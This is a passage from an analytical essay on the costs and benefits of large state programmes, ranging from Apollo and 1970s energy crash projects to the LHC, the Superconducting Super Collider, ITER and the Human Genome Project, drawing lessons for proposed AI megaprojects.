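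The 30 cents is only a rough estimate. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot* put it at $1.60, close to their comparison figure for ordinary spending at the time. In both versions, NASA's contracts did no more for local output than other government spending would have, and neither version found technological spillovers to other local firms. The study also leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing. A comparison between counties can't detect a benefit that reached all of them equally, such as a cheaper computer chip.

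NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* reports a more encouraging result. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat collected the records of more than 2,200 contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush ran. They compared later patenting in the counties and fields that received much of its money with patenting in those that received little. Patenting in the heavily funded places surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew for decades. By 1970, American patenting in the fields the agency had supported was over 50 percent higher than in Britain and France.

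A later version of the study, summarised in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2023), found that doubling the agency-funded share of a field's patents in an area was associated with 30 percent more patents there by 1970. The places that gained include Silicon Valley and the Boston area. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, think the effect lasted because firms, universities and skilled people attracted one another. The effect was no stronger where the government kept funding more research after the war.

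These gains may also overstate the net benefit. Most of the growth was in counties that were already strong in those fields before the war, and some of it may have come at the expense of places that engineers left. The comparison with Britain and France is less informative than it seems, since the war damaged both countries much more. Gross also found that during the war the government ordered inventors to keep many patent applications secret, at times over half of those in fields such as radar and atomic energy. This discouraged firms from working in those fields and slowed inventions that would have built on the secret ones. We should therefore expect fewer spillovers from a secret project than from an open one.

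The two studies are compatible if side benefits depend on the kind of work done. Kantor said on the American Economic Association's podcast *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the space race mostly combined and sped up existing ideas. Hertzfeld reports that only about 9 percent of NASA's budget went to basic research. By contrast, the wartime agency worked on dozens of problems at once, from radar to malaria, and many of the results had obvious civilian uses. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), Gross and Sampat argue that people looking for a wartime model should often choose this wider effort over the bomb project. The explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only two programmes and the researchers measured different things.

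Other economists are more positive about spillovers. In *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo used patent citations to trace how other industries drew on space technology, and found that it helped innovation and growth, especially in the 1960s and 1970s. Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026) conclude that public research spending is an effective way to sustain growth. Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of using the Moon landing as a model for policy. Public research could well pay for itself on average even if a programme that spends most of its money on rockets does not.

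Large programmes can therefore change particular places and fields for decades. But these spillovers are a weak reason to start one, because a government that wants new technology and skilled workers can fund research directly, without also paying to develop an airliner. Whalley advises asking how much completing the mission is worth.

### What prestige is worth

For Concorde and Apollo, much of that worth was prestige. Prestige is a real benefit, since people enjoy their country's achievements, and Kennedy's government had good reason to care whether other countries thought the Soviet system was ahead. But it has no market price. Economists have asked households what they would pay for their country to host the Olympics, another kind of project known for overruns. The answers are only rough, because people can name any sum without having to pay it.

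Another approach is to work out how much the prestige would have to be worth to justify the cost. Apollo cost $309 billion in 2025 dollars, and there were about 200 million Americans, so it cost each around $1,500, or a little over $100 a year. Even with no spillovers, it would have been worth the money if the average American valued the landings at that much. Some people surely did, though polls of the time suggest most did not.

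Prestige also depends on how the project turns out. In 1970 British officials warned that national morale would suffer if no foreign airline bought Concorde, and none did. Yet many people in Britain, including many who could never have afforded a ticket, were proud of it for as long as it flew.

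## The energy crash programmes of the 1970s and 1980s

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut off shipments during a war in the Middle East. Over the next decade, American politicians started several large programmes to replace foreign oil, citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Some never produced a working plant, and one produced a plant that worked but could not sell its gas at a profit. Concorde had similarly flown well, but no airline outside Britain and France bought it.

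### Project Independence

In *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, Nixon pledged that the United States would be able to meet its energy needs from its own resources by 1980. He called this Project Independence and set the goal "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project". He took both projects as evidence that Americans could do extraordinary things when they had a clear goal. He did not mention the supersonic airliner, which his administration had backed and Congress had cancelled two years earlier.

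Nixon also promised to spend far more than the Manhattan Project had cost, and the government did. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress, puts federal spending on energy research from 1975 to 1980 at $40 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $22 billion for the Manhattan Project.

Imports rose anyway. *Nixon's Energy Policy* (Denzer 2016) quotes an increase of 370 percent between Nixon's first year in office and 1977. That comparison is unfair to Project Independence because it starts more than four years before the speech. But in 1980 the United States still imported more than a third of its oil, about the same share as in 1973. It became a net exporter of energy only in 2019, largely because companies had learned to extract oil and gas from shale. The next seven presidents, from Ford to Obama,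 endorsed Nixon's goal, according to *Back to Basics on Energy Policy* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Synthetic fuels, or synfuels, are liquid fuels and gas made from coal or from oil shale, a rock rich in organic matter. In 1975 President Ford proposed a $100 billion corporation to finance them and other energy projects. Alan Greenspan, then his chief economic adviser, thought it inappropriate and wrote that "its appeal, especially its political appeal, is its central virtue". The oil crisis had eased by then, and Congress ignored the plan.

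A second oil shock in 1979 revived the idea. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2013) describes how politicians bid against one another. A House committee proposed $2 billion for synfuels, the full House passed $3 billion, and a Senate committee began considering $5 billion. In July President Carter asked for $88 billion, in a plan his staff and the Treasury had drafted hurriedly. Breetz found that no interest group had lobbied for anything so large, although critics later called the programme pork. Oil companies and environmentalists opposed the plan, and the coal industry supported it only reluctantly. Politicians wanted to be seen doing something big, and the people who knew how to build the plants had little say in the targets.

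In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and set national goals of 500,000 barrels a day of capacity by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. In *The Death of Synfuels*, published in *Resources*, the economist Hans Landsberg wrote that one plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, use 7 million tons of coal a year and might cover a square mile. The first goal required ten such plants within seven years, and nobody had built one. The 1992 goal required 40 plants, which at Landsberg's figures would cost $140 billion to $180 billion. Even the full $88 billion planned for the corporation would have left private companies to provide much of the money, and slightly less than $20 billion of it was available at the start.

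The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that producing 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, or 6 to 12 percent of the goal, would be a major achievement. According to Resources' *Synfuels* (1983), only two major plants were under construction in January 1983. They had a combined capacity of 32,000 barrels a day, and both had started with government help before the corporation existed.

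Oil prices had begun to fall in mid-1982, and companies dropped their projects one after another. In 1984 Congress withdrew the production target and nearly half of the corporation's spending authority. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill to close the corporation the following April, although the original law did not allow it to end before September 1992.

The plants had mixed results. Cool Water in California, which turned coal into gas and burned it to make electricity, did well. An oil-shale plant in Colorado had serious technical problems. The largest plant, Great Plains in North Dakota, began selling gas made from coal in late 1984, but its owners could not make money at the gas prices of the time. They defaulted on a $1.5 billion loan guaranteed by the Energy Department, which took over the plant. A power cooperative bought it in 1988 for a fraction of its original cost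 and ran it for decades.

The public lost much less than $88 billion, partly because the corporation relied on price guarantees. If the government guarantees a producer $60 a barrel and the market price is $30, it pays the $30 difference on every barrel the plant sells, but it pays nothing if the plant never works. A loan guarantee like the one for Great Plains instead requires the government to pay when the project fails.

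Landsberg blamed much of the failure on the production target. He thought the corporation should have tried to learn which processes worked, and that its managers behaved like investment bankers screening borrowers. But he also thought abolishing the corporation might prove unwise, because oil would become expensive again and the programme was meant as insurance. This is a reasonable defence of spending on fuel that turned out to be unnecessary, but it is less persuasive for this corporation. By 1987 the country had under a tenth of the intended capacity, which would have offered very little protection even if oil prices had stayed high.

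### The Clinch River Breeder Reactor

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning the common form of uranium into plutonium. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission arranged with electricity companies to build a demonstration breeder on the Clinch River in Tennessee.

| When | Estimated total cost | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $699 million | 1 |
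| 1982 | $3.4 billion | 4.9 |
| December 1982 | $3.6 billion | 5.2 |
| September 1983 | $4.2 billion | 6.0 |

The first two figures come from a 1982 report by GAO, which counted six revisions. The third is from GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982). GAO noted that this figure left out the plutonium to fuel the reactor. The last is the sum of the $1.66 billion already spent and the $2.5 billion still needed, both from GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). Prices roughly doubled over those ten years, so the real increase was closer to threefold. Ralph Nader, who opposed the reactor, compared an early estimate of $400 million with a final one of $8 billion, an overrun of 1,900 percent.

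By September 1983, finishing the reactor would have cost more than three times the original price of the whole project. On 26 October the Senate voted 56 to 40 to stop funding it.

In Michaud's interview *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, the economist Linda Cohen said that planners in the 1960s had backed the breeder reactor because they expected electricity use to keep growing fast, uranium to run short and ordinary nuclear power to boom. By 1975 none of this was still true, but plans to build the reactor continued for another eight years. As its cost rose, officials cut the research budget to pay for it. Cohen thinks the country therefore lost the chance to learn things about breeders that might have been useful later.

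### The 1980 law on fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In October 1980 Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration power plant around the end of the century. Its sponsors expected the programme to cost about $20 billion over 20 years.

Congress never provided money on that scale. Fusion budgets fell in real terms during the 1980s, the United States did not build the engineering device, and no demonstration plant existed in 2000. ITER, an international reactor with some of the same aims, was still under construction in 2026.

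This episode probably should not count as a failed crash programme, because Congress set the goal but did not fund the crash programme to meet it. It is therefore weak evidence about what $20 billion would have achieved, but better evidence that a deadline set in law does not bind the people who write later budgets.

### Why demonstration projects are hard to stop

The best-known study of such programmes, *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991), examines six federal attempts to develop technology for commercial use: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Because these case histories are not a random sample and all come from aerospace or energy, their failure rate can't be generalised to government projects as a whole.

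Cohen told Michaud that only the satellites had proved worth their cost. They led to an industry worth billions of dollars. She counted solar cells as a technical success that had not produced much of an industry. She called the other four programmes failures, and not only because they lost money. A government can reasonably pay to find out whether something works, but she objected that officials had failed to change these programmes once they seemed not to work.

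Solar cells look much better now than they did in 1991. They have become one of the cheapest ways to make electricity, although Japan, Germany and China deserve much of the credit. At least one of the book's verdicts therefore depended on when the economists made it. The programme that looks better in hindsight was for a product that could be made in small units and sold to early customers who had no cheaper source of power, such as satellite operators.

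The argument about why projects are hard to stop is mainly political. A laboratory studying alternatives to a reactor design employs few people, whereas a construction project places contracts in many congressional districts and creates jobs years before anyone knows whether the technology will work. The cost is spread over all taxpayers, few of whom will write to a senator about it. Cohen said that researchers see this too and learn to make a project so big that it "becomes a monster in its own right". Nemet (2023), in *Publicly funded demonstrations*, quotes the book's general claim that government projects will be "susceptible to performance underruns and cost overruns".

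Clinch River and the Space Launch System fit this very well. But Congress stopped the airliner before there was a prototype, and abolished the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in under six years. The corporation's projects were also easier to abandon because private companies had their own money at risk and left when prices fell.

Later work is less pessimistic. ITIF's *U.S. May Need New Agency to Bridge Gap Between Clean Energy R&D* (2017) concluded from the previous decade's clean-energy projects that failed demonstrations need not be kept going to protect local jobs, though large ones still might be. Refusing to fund any demonstrations also has a drawback. Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus point out in *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (2018) that private investors have little reason to pay for the first full-scale plant, because their competitors can learn from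 it for free.

### One state customer or a market

Stine's comparison, in 2008 dollars, shows that these programmes were not short of money by the standards of their models:

| Programme | Total | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
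| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Stine's Apollo total is well below Dreier's because it leaves out overheads and adjusts for inflation differently. The last column is also relevant to Chessen and Martell's proposal for AI, which takes 0.4 percent of GDP as the yearly cost of both projects. In Stine's figures, that was the cost in the peak year. Apollo's average year cost less than half as much as its peak, so a programme on Apollo's scale would need much less than $100 billion a year.

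In the late 1970s energy research received as much per year as Apollo had, though the economy was larger and the money was divided among many technologies. Stine considers three other differences more important. The threat was economic, not military, even if Carter called the effort the moral equivalent of war. Energy had to be clean, cheap enough to sell and drawn from varied sources, and these goals sometimes conflicted. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas private buyers would decide whether a new fuel succeeded.

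Unclear goals explain less than she suggests, and less than the difference in customers does. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a goal as definite as Kennedy's, with a numerical target and a deadline, and Landsberg thought that goal did harm. This also counts against the lesson Nixon took from Apollo.

A plant that makes synthetic oil for $60 a barrel would succeed if ordinary oil cost $70 but fail if the price then fell to $30, even though the plant worked as well as before. The atomic bomb could not have failed this way, because the army had no cheaper supplier and wanted the bomb at almost any price. The army also needed only a few bombs, whereas a new fuel matters only if companies build dozens of plants and each makes a profit.

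High oil prices also undermine the energy programmes they inspire, because people use less oil and companies drill for more. This eventually brings the price down, and the programmes lose both their market and their political support. In a weapons race, a rival state may also react in ways that undermine an American programme, but it does not usually make the weapon unnecessary.

Some politicians still used the Manhattan Project as a model for energy policy even after these programmes. In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 256 to 172 against an amendment called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, which had seven separate technical aims, from cheaper alternative cars to fusion.

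### The French nuclear programme

France shows that a state can transform an energy system quickly. After the oil shock, its government greatly expanded a nuclear programme that had begun a few years earlier. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, calls it the most successful expansion of a complex, expensive technology in the recent history of industrialised countries. France built 58 reactors, which supplied close to 80 percent of its electricity by 2000. Three-quarters of their capacity came into service in the 1980s. The reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months in an American sample.

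A few well-coordinated state bodies made the decisions, with almost no public influence. Électricité de France, the national electricity company, ordered the reactors in large batches of the same design and managed construction with thousands of its own engineers. As a state monopoly, it had no competitor that could sell cheaper power to its customers. France had in effect turned reactors from a commercial product back into something built for one state customer.

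The French nuclear programme had also started with a working design, licensed from the American company Westinghouse. When French engineers altered that design and then replaced it with their own, the advantages faded. The first six reactors took an average of 63 months each to build, and the last four took 126. Real construction costs per unit of capacity rose by a factor of 2.5 even without those last four, a modest increase for nuclear power, which has some of the worst overruns of any industry. Running costs stayed flat, and Grubler still considers the electricity attractively cheap.

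The same institutions were unsuccessful with a new technology, the large breeder reactor Superphénix. It cost about 65 billion francs over its life, while building all 58 ordinary reactors cost 480 billion, though the figures are not strictly comparable. The French record is therefore better evidence for using crash programmes to build many copies of a proven machine than for using them to invent one.

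### Cheap research that paid

The American energy effort also had successes that nobody compared to Apollo. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) found significant economic, environmental and security benefits from the Energy Department's work on fossil fuels and energy efficiency since 1978. The 39 programmes the council examined had cost $13 billion and returned $40 billion, according to International Information Programs' *National Research Council Survey on U.S. Energy Efficiency Programs* (2001).

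Nearly three-quarters of that return came from three efficiency programmes, on refrigerators, fluorescent lighting and window coatings, which together cost about $11 million. The other 36 programmes therefore returned roughly $10 billion on $13 billion. The three products had to compete for private buyers and succeeded, though efficiency standards helped refrigerators. If the refrigerator compressor had failed, the department would have lost a few million dollars and could have ended the project without opposition from senators.

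Citing only the refrigerators would repeat the mistake of citing only Apollo, but the efficiency results hold up even when the forgotten projects are included. ACHR News' *Efficiency Efforts Are Paying Off* reports that the 17 efficiency programmes in the study accounted for about a fifth of the $7.3 billion the department had spent on such research and produced a net benefit of $30 billion. Even if every other efficiency project had been worthless, that benefit would far exceed the department's total spending on efficiency research.

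## Big science projects: CERN, ITER, the Superconducting Super Collider and others

Unlike synthetic fuel, which had to compete with cheap oil, a particle accelerator doesn't have to compete in a market, because governments pay for it and physicists use it. It mostly needs engineers who can build it and governments that keep paying. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, finished its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) late and over budget, then used it to discover the Higgs boson. The US Congress cancelled a larger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), after the country had spent about $2 billion on it. Seven partners are still building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, 20 years after they signed its treaty. People who call for a "CERN for AI" take their model from the only one of these three projects that has been finished.

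### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons around a 27 km ring and collides them. Physicists wanted it mainly to look for the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964 to explain why other particles have mass. CERN's member states approved it in 1996 with 2.6 billion Swiss francs for construction, but they also cut the laboratory's budget by 900 million francs and set aside no money for unexpected costs.

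In September 2001 CERN's managers announced that they needed another 850 million francs. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) lists where the money had gone. Assembling the superconducting magnets cost 180 million more than planned, and unplanned prototypes and outside contractors cost 150 million each. Computing took 120 million, and digging a cavern for one of the detectors took 70 million. Countries outside CERN had also contributed 50 million less than expected.

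Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general, called this an overrun of 18 percent, because only 480 million of the extra 850 million francs was for items in the original LHC budget. The full 850 million was an overrun of 33 percent. Roger Cashmore, who ran CERN's collider programmes, thought that prudent people would have expected the increase. "In the US you would take the base price and add 40%," he said in Physics World's *Collider costs shake CERN*. That would have made the budget 3.64 billion francs, more than the 3.45 billion CERN now expected to spend. With a margin like the one James Webb gave Apollo, the LHC would still have been within budget in 2001.

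The delegates from the member states were angry anyway, mostly because nobody had warned them. CERN borrowed money, postponed the start from 2006 to 2007 and moved staff and funds from other experiments. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) describes managers slashing programmes that did not directly support the LHC. One CERN physicist estimated that only half of his colleagues wanted to work on the LHC. Its accounts don't include the research that the others lost to it.

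CERN switched the LHC on in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed, and the resulting burst of helium damaged dozens of magnets. Strickland (2008), in *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped*, reported a repair bill of $21 million and a planned restart the following summer. The LHC restarted in November 2009, and CERN then ran it at about half its intended energy to be safe. That was enough energy to find the Higgs boson, which physicists announced in July 2012.

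The physicist and historian Michael Riordan puts the final construction cost at more than 4.3 billion francs, about 54 percent over the 1996 estimate of 2.8 billion. Riordan (2016) adds that salaries and the parts that countries donated brought the total close to $10 billion.

### What a standing laboratory made easier

CERN had been building accelerators since the 1950s, and each new one reused parts of earlier ones. It built the Large Hadron Collider in a tunnel it had dug for an earlier collider. Lyndon Evans, who led the project, had decades of experience with such machines and a team that already worked together. When something went wrong, the engineers reported to physicists who would use the machine and could judge what to sacrifice.

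The LHC's funding was also steadier. CERN's members pay cash into a common budget, in shares based on national income, and the laboratory decides how to spend it. A government that disliked the LHC could not simply refuse to fund it and keep paying for CERN's other work. Cost overruns went to CERN's Council, where officials from the member states usually decide by consensus. No legislature voted on the LHC each year, and Riordan notes that none could subpoena its managers.

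This arrangement protects a bad project as well as a good one. But CERN's Council did restrain the LHC before approving it. Riordan argues that because the Council's members also had to pay for other sciences, they made CERN find contributions from outside Europe before they gave final approval. By 1996 more than 20 countries had promised money or equipment, among them Japan, India, Russia and the United States. CERN was still building the machine itself and used these contributions as a supplement, rather than dividing the whole machine among the donors.

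CERN was lucky too. When American physicists planned the Superconducting Super Collider in the early 1980s, few thought the Higgs boson might be light enough for a machine like the LHC to find.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Reagan administration backed the Superconducting Super Collider to restore American leadership in particle physics. Its ring would have been 87 km around, and its collisions would have been almost three times as energetic as those the Large Hadron Collider was designed to produce. The first cost estimates were a little over $4 billion. By 1989 the estimate was $5.9 billion, and a senior Energy Department official said that the department would either build the collider for that price or not build it at all. By 1993 the estimate was nearly $11 billion, according to the American Physical Society. The United States cancelled the project after spending about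 $2 billion on it.

In late 1989 the SSC's designers concluded that they needed roughly $2 billion more to be sure of the intended collision rate. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky proposed cutting the energy by an eighth to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly everyone else insisted on the full energy, citing scientific reasons. Riordan thinks the reasons were mainly political, because a smaller machine would have been too similar to the one CERN was planning, and Congress might have asked why the United States did not just join CERN. *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), by the Congressional Budget Office, had already listed joining CERN among the options.

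The SSC's supporters had always counted on money from outside the federal government. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* puts the expected contribution from foreign governments and Texas, the host state, at $2.6 billion. Texas promised $900 million and had paid $400 million when the project ended. The other $1.7 billion was to come from foreign governments, but they contributed very little. The US government was asking them to be junior partners in a project meant to put the United States ahead of them.

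Japan was the best hope for foreign funding of the collider. Early in 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton would have asked the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion. White House staff advised against sending it, and Clinton never did. In one memo, which Riordan found in Clinton's presidential library, they warned that Japan might conclude that the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia.

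Building in Texas also meant starting from scratch. Many physicists had wanted to put the collider beside Fermilab, an accelerator laboratory near Chicago, but the Energy Department opened the site to competition because it was politically impossible to give one state a project promising over 2,000 jobs without letting others bid. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that the new site added about $2 billion to the cost. Several of the best accelerator builders would not move to Texas, so the project hired engineers from the shrinking defence industry, who clashed with the physicists over how to run it. The project had no working system for tracking costs and schedules until about 1992, and by then Congress thought the project was out of control.

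Riordan sympathizes with the physicists, and he thinks CERN did well because scientists kept control. But he told Scientific American that the Energy Department had been "partially correct" to doubt that physicists could manage something so large. CERN's managers, who were physicists, also failed to notice 850 million francs of extra costs until late, but they had more time to recover.

In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to build the SSC, but Congress canceled it in October 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the budget deficit had become a major political issue. Of the 113 first-term members who took part in the decisive House vote, 81 opposed the collider. *Looking Back* (1993), published days later by the American Institute of Physics, found that opponents said the country could not afford the collider and that few politicians had ever called the science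 bad.

The SSC lacked a reason that mattered to people outside physics. Riordan concludes that it was too large and expensive for any single nation, but the United States alone paid for Apollo, which cost more than ten times as much in real terms. The SSC's cancellation helped the LHC by leaving it as the only candidate for the next big collider. If Congress had kept the SSC, CERN's members might well have refused to pay for a weaker machine, in which case nobody would now cite the LHC as a model.

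### ITER's estimates and deadlines

ITER is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heat fed into its fuel. The idea came out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price, and the remaining partners then redesigned the reactor to cost half as much. The United States rejoined in 2003. In 2006, it signed a treaty with the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia that relied on the cheaper design and a cost estimate from 2001.

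| Plan | Construction cost | First operation | First use of full fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €5.9 billion (2008 prices) | 2016 | |
| 2010 | About €16 billion | 2019, soon moved to 2020 | |
| 2016 | About $22 billion | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | At least €5 billion more | 2034 | 2039 |

The first cost comes from the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017), the second from IEEE Spectrum's *Fusion Is Not Free*, and the third from Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general. Most of the rest is in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The last delay is less serious than it looks, because the operation planned for 2025 was a brief test of an unfinished machine, whereas the one in 2034 will start two years of research. The start of operation with the full deuterium-tritium fuel, which matters more, was delayed by four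 years.

Nobody knows what ITER will cost in total. The members supply most of it as finished components, and Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* explains that officials cannot add up the costs because each member pays its own suppliers in its own currency. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* reported that the US Energy Department had extrapolated a total of $65 billion from American costs. ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, rejected that figure and stood by his estimate of $22 billion.

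Europe's share of ITER's cost more than quadrupled, from €2.7 billion in the original plan to €12 billion by 2019, both in 2008 prices, according to Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. The later figure may include some overheads that the earlier one left out. The European Court of Auditors now puts the cost of everything Europe has promised to deliver at €25.8 billion in 2024 prices.

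### How dividing up the reactor raised its cost

Europe agreed to supply five-elevenths of ITER's construction and each of the other members one-eleventh. The members wanted their own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they divided up the components instead of paying cash and letting one organisation buy everything.

The treaty gives each component a fixed value in credits. *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) from Fusion for Energy, the agency that buys Europe's components, confirms that a member earns those credits whatever it spends. Suppose a magnet is worth 100 credits and the member supplying it expects to spend €100 million. If the central ITER Organization then changes the design and the cost rises to €180 million, the member still earns 100 credits, and it, not the ITER Organization, pays the extra €80 million.

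ITER's design went through many changes, partly because the members had divided up the work before the design was mature. The changes most affected the reactor building, which Europe was responsible for. Its specifications changed whenever engineers altered something that had to fit inside. By the end of 2015, Europe's agency had overrun its budget for components by more than €2 billion.

The head of the ITER Organization could not settle such problems quickly, because he had little power over the seven national agencies doing the buying. He had seven deputies, one from each member. The European Commission found that the Asian members drew up schedules that assumed success, whereas Europe and the United States allowed separately for delays, so a combined timetable mixed dates based on different assumptions.

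ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, consists of nine sectors. Europe was to make seven and South Korea two, but the European companies had prolonged technical and organisational problems, and in 2016 ITER's members transferred two of Europe's sectors to Korea. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over radiation shielding. Later that year the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, announced defects in the sectors and in the thermal shields that surround them.

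A critical management review in 2013 led to reforms. In 2015 a new director-general received authority over all technical matters and cut the number of deputies from seven to two. The members also created a reserve fund so that the ITER Organization would pay for the changes it ordered. These reforms addressed the right problems, but they came eight years after the treaty took effect, and the project still missed its 2016 schedule. The pandemic was partly responsible, but the schedule also had no allowance for delay, even though American reviewers had recommended two years.

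### ITER in late 2026

Assembly is now going well. On 25 and 26 November 2026 workers lowered the seventh of the reactor's nine main modules into place. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two should be in place by the middle of 2027. The sixth had gone in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget in 2024 and 2025. Both claims use the 2024 plan as their baseline, and ITER is 18 years behind its original plan.

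ITER's members adopted the 2024 plan only as a working document. Under the plan, the project ends in 2059, but the treaty expires in 2042 and the members can extend it by only ten years. A French decree also requires the reactor to be operating by April 2037, which leaves less than three years for further delay unless France extends the deadline.

All seven ITER members have stayed since 2006. Russia still takes part despite European sanctions over its war in Ukraine (Euronews, *Europe has cut ties with Russia*, 2026). The treaty forbids Europe, as the host, to withdraw. Britain and France had bound themselves to Concorde in much the same way.

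### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the full sequence of human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. Its leaders announced its completion in April 2003, more than two years early. It cost American taxpayers about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China shared the work, and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for a large part of it.

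The Human Genome Project, like ITER, was international work divided among many institutions, but its parts did not have to fit together physically. One laboratory could sequence its stretch of a chromosome without waiting for another, and if it fell behind, another could take over. In 1996 the laboratories agreed to publish new sequence within about a day, so everyone could see who was delivering. Sequencing machines also improved quickly, and the laboratories could do most of their sequencing late, when it was cheap, whereas a reactor builder has to order the magnets long before the end. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would finish first, and the public project sped up.

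The Human Genome Project's success depended a little on the definition of "finished". About 8 percent of the genome was too repetitive for the methods of the time, and researchers completed it only in 2022. But the project's leaders had openly set a standard that excluded this part, and biologists could use the other 92 percent immediately.

### The International Space Station

In 1984 President Reagan proposed a space station that would cost $8 billion and be ready within a decade. NASA spent years redesigning it, and the first piece reached orbit in 1998. Most estimates of its total cost, including the Shuttle flights that carried it up, are well over $100 billion. The station has had people on board since November 2000.

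Congress nearly canceled the space station too. In June 1993, four months before Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, the House voted 216 to 215 to keep the station. Europe, Japan and Canada had already signed agreements to build parts of it. Later that year the Clinton administration brought in Russia, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere, and in 1994 the station survived by more than 100 votes.

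Foreign partners probably helped the space station survive, since cancelling it would have meant breaking promises to allies and abandoning a policy towards Russia. But at the time, the American Institute of Physics attributed its survival to jobs, because the station supported far more of them than the collider did, and in more places. Both factors helped the station, and it is hard to say how many votes each won.

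Russia's participation also held up the other partners, because its government was short of money and delivered a living module about two years late. But after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, Russian capsules kept the station occupied for more than two years while no Shuttle could fly.

### Whether cooperation causes the overruns

Governments usually look for partners when a project is too expensive or too difficult to attempt alone. Cooperative projects could therefore overrun more than national ones even if cooperation did no harm. Suppose hard projects always overrun by 100 percent and easy ones by 20 percent, with or without partners. If 80 percent of cooperative projects are hard but only 20 percent of national ones are, cooperative projects will overrun by an average of 84 percent and national ones by 36 percent.

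The SSC was essentially a national project, and its cost estimate rose by 86 percent in four years, with most of the machine still unbuilt. The LHC was international, and its cost overrun was about 54 percent for the whole of construction. This is some evidence against blaming overruns on international cooperation in general, although the LHC was smaller and already had a tunnel.

ITER has no national counterpart of the same size, so nobody can say how much one country would have paid for it. Europe and Japan built a smaller fusion machine, JT-60SA, in Japan, with the partners supplying components as they do for ITER. In 2017 the European Commission described the project as on budget and on time. An electrical fault in 2021 then delayed it by more than two years, but it still went much better than ITER, with two main partners instead of seven and an existing laboratory.

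Six national laboratories each built part of the Spallation Neutron Source, a $1.4 billion U.S. research facility at Oak Ridge, and finished it in 2006 on time and on budget. The Energy Department was the only funder and could overrule any of the laboratories. Dividing the work therefore need not ruin a project if someone has the authority and money to settle disputes. ITER had nobody like that for most of its first decade. The European Commission's evidence on this is fairly direct, because it describes how specific design changes led to specific costs.

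Studies of larger numbers of facilities help only a little. In 2008 GAO found that the Energy Department's science office had kept most of its construction projects within budget and on schedule, so big scientific instruments don't always overrun. But most of those projects were American and much smaller than the LHC. Maiani (2002), in *Changing the culture of big science*, noted that CERN's previous collider had overrun by about the same percentage as the LHC had by then. Because the LHC cost three times as much, the same percentage was too large a sum for CERN to absorb without a crisis.

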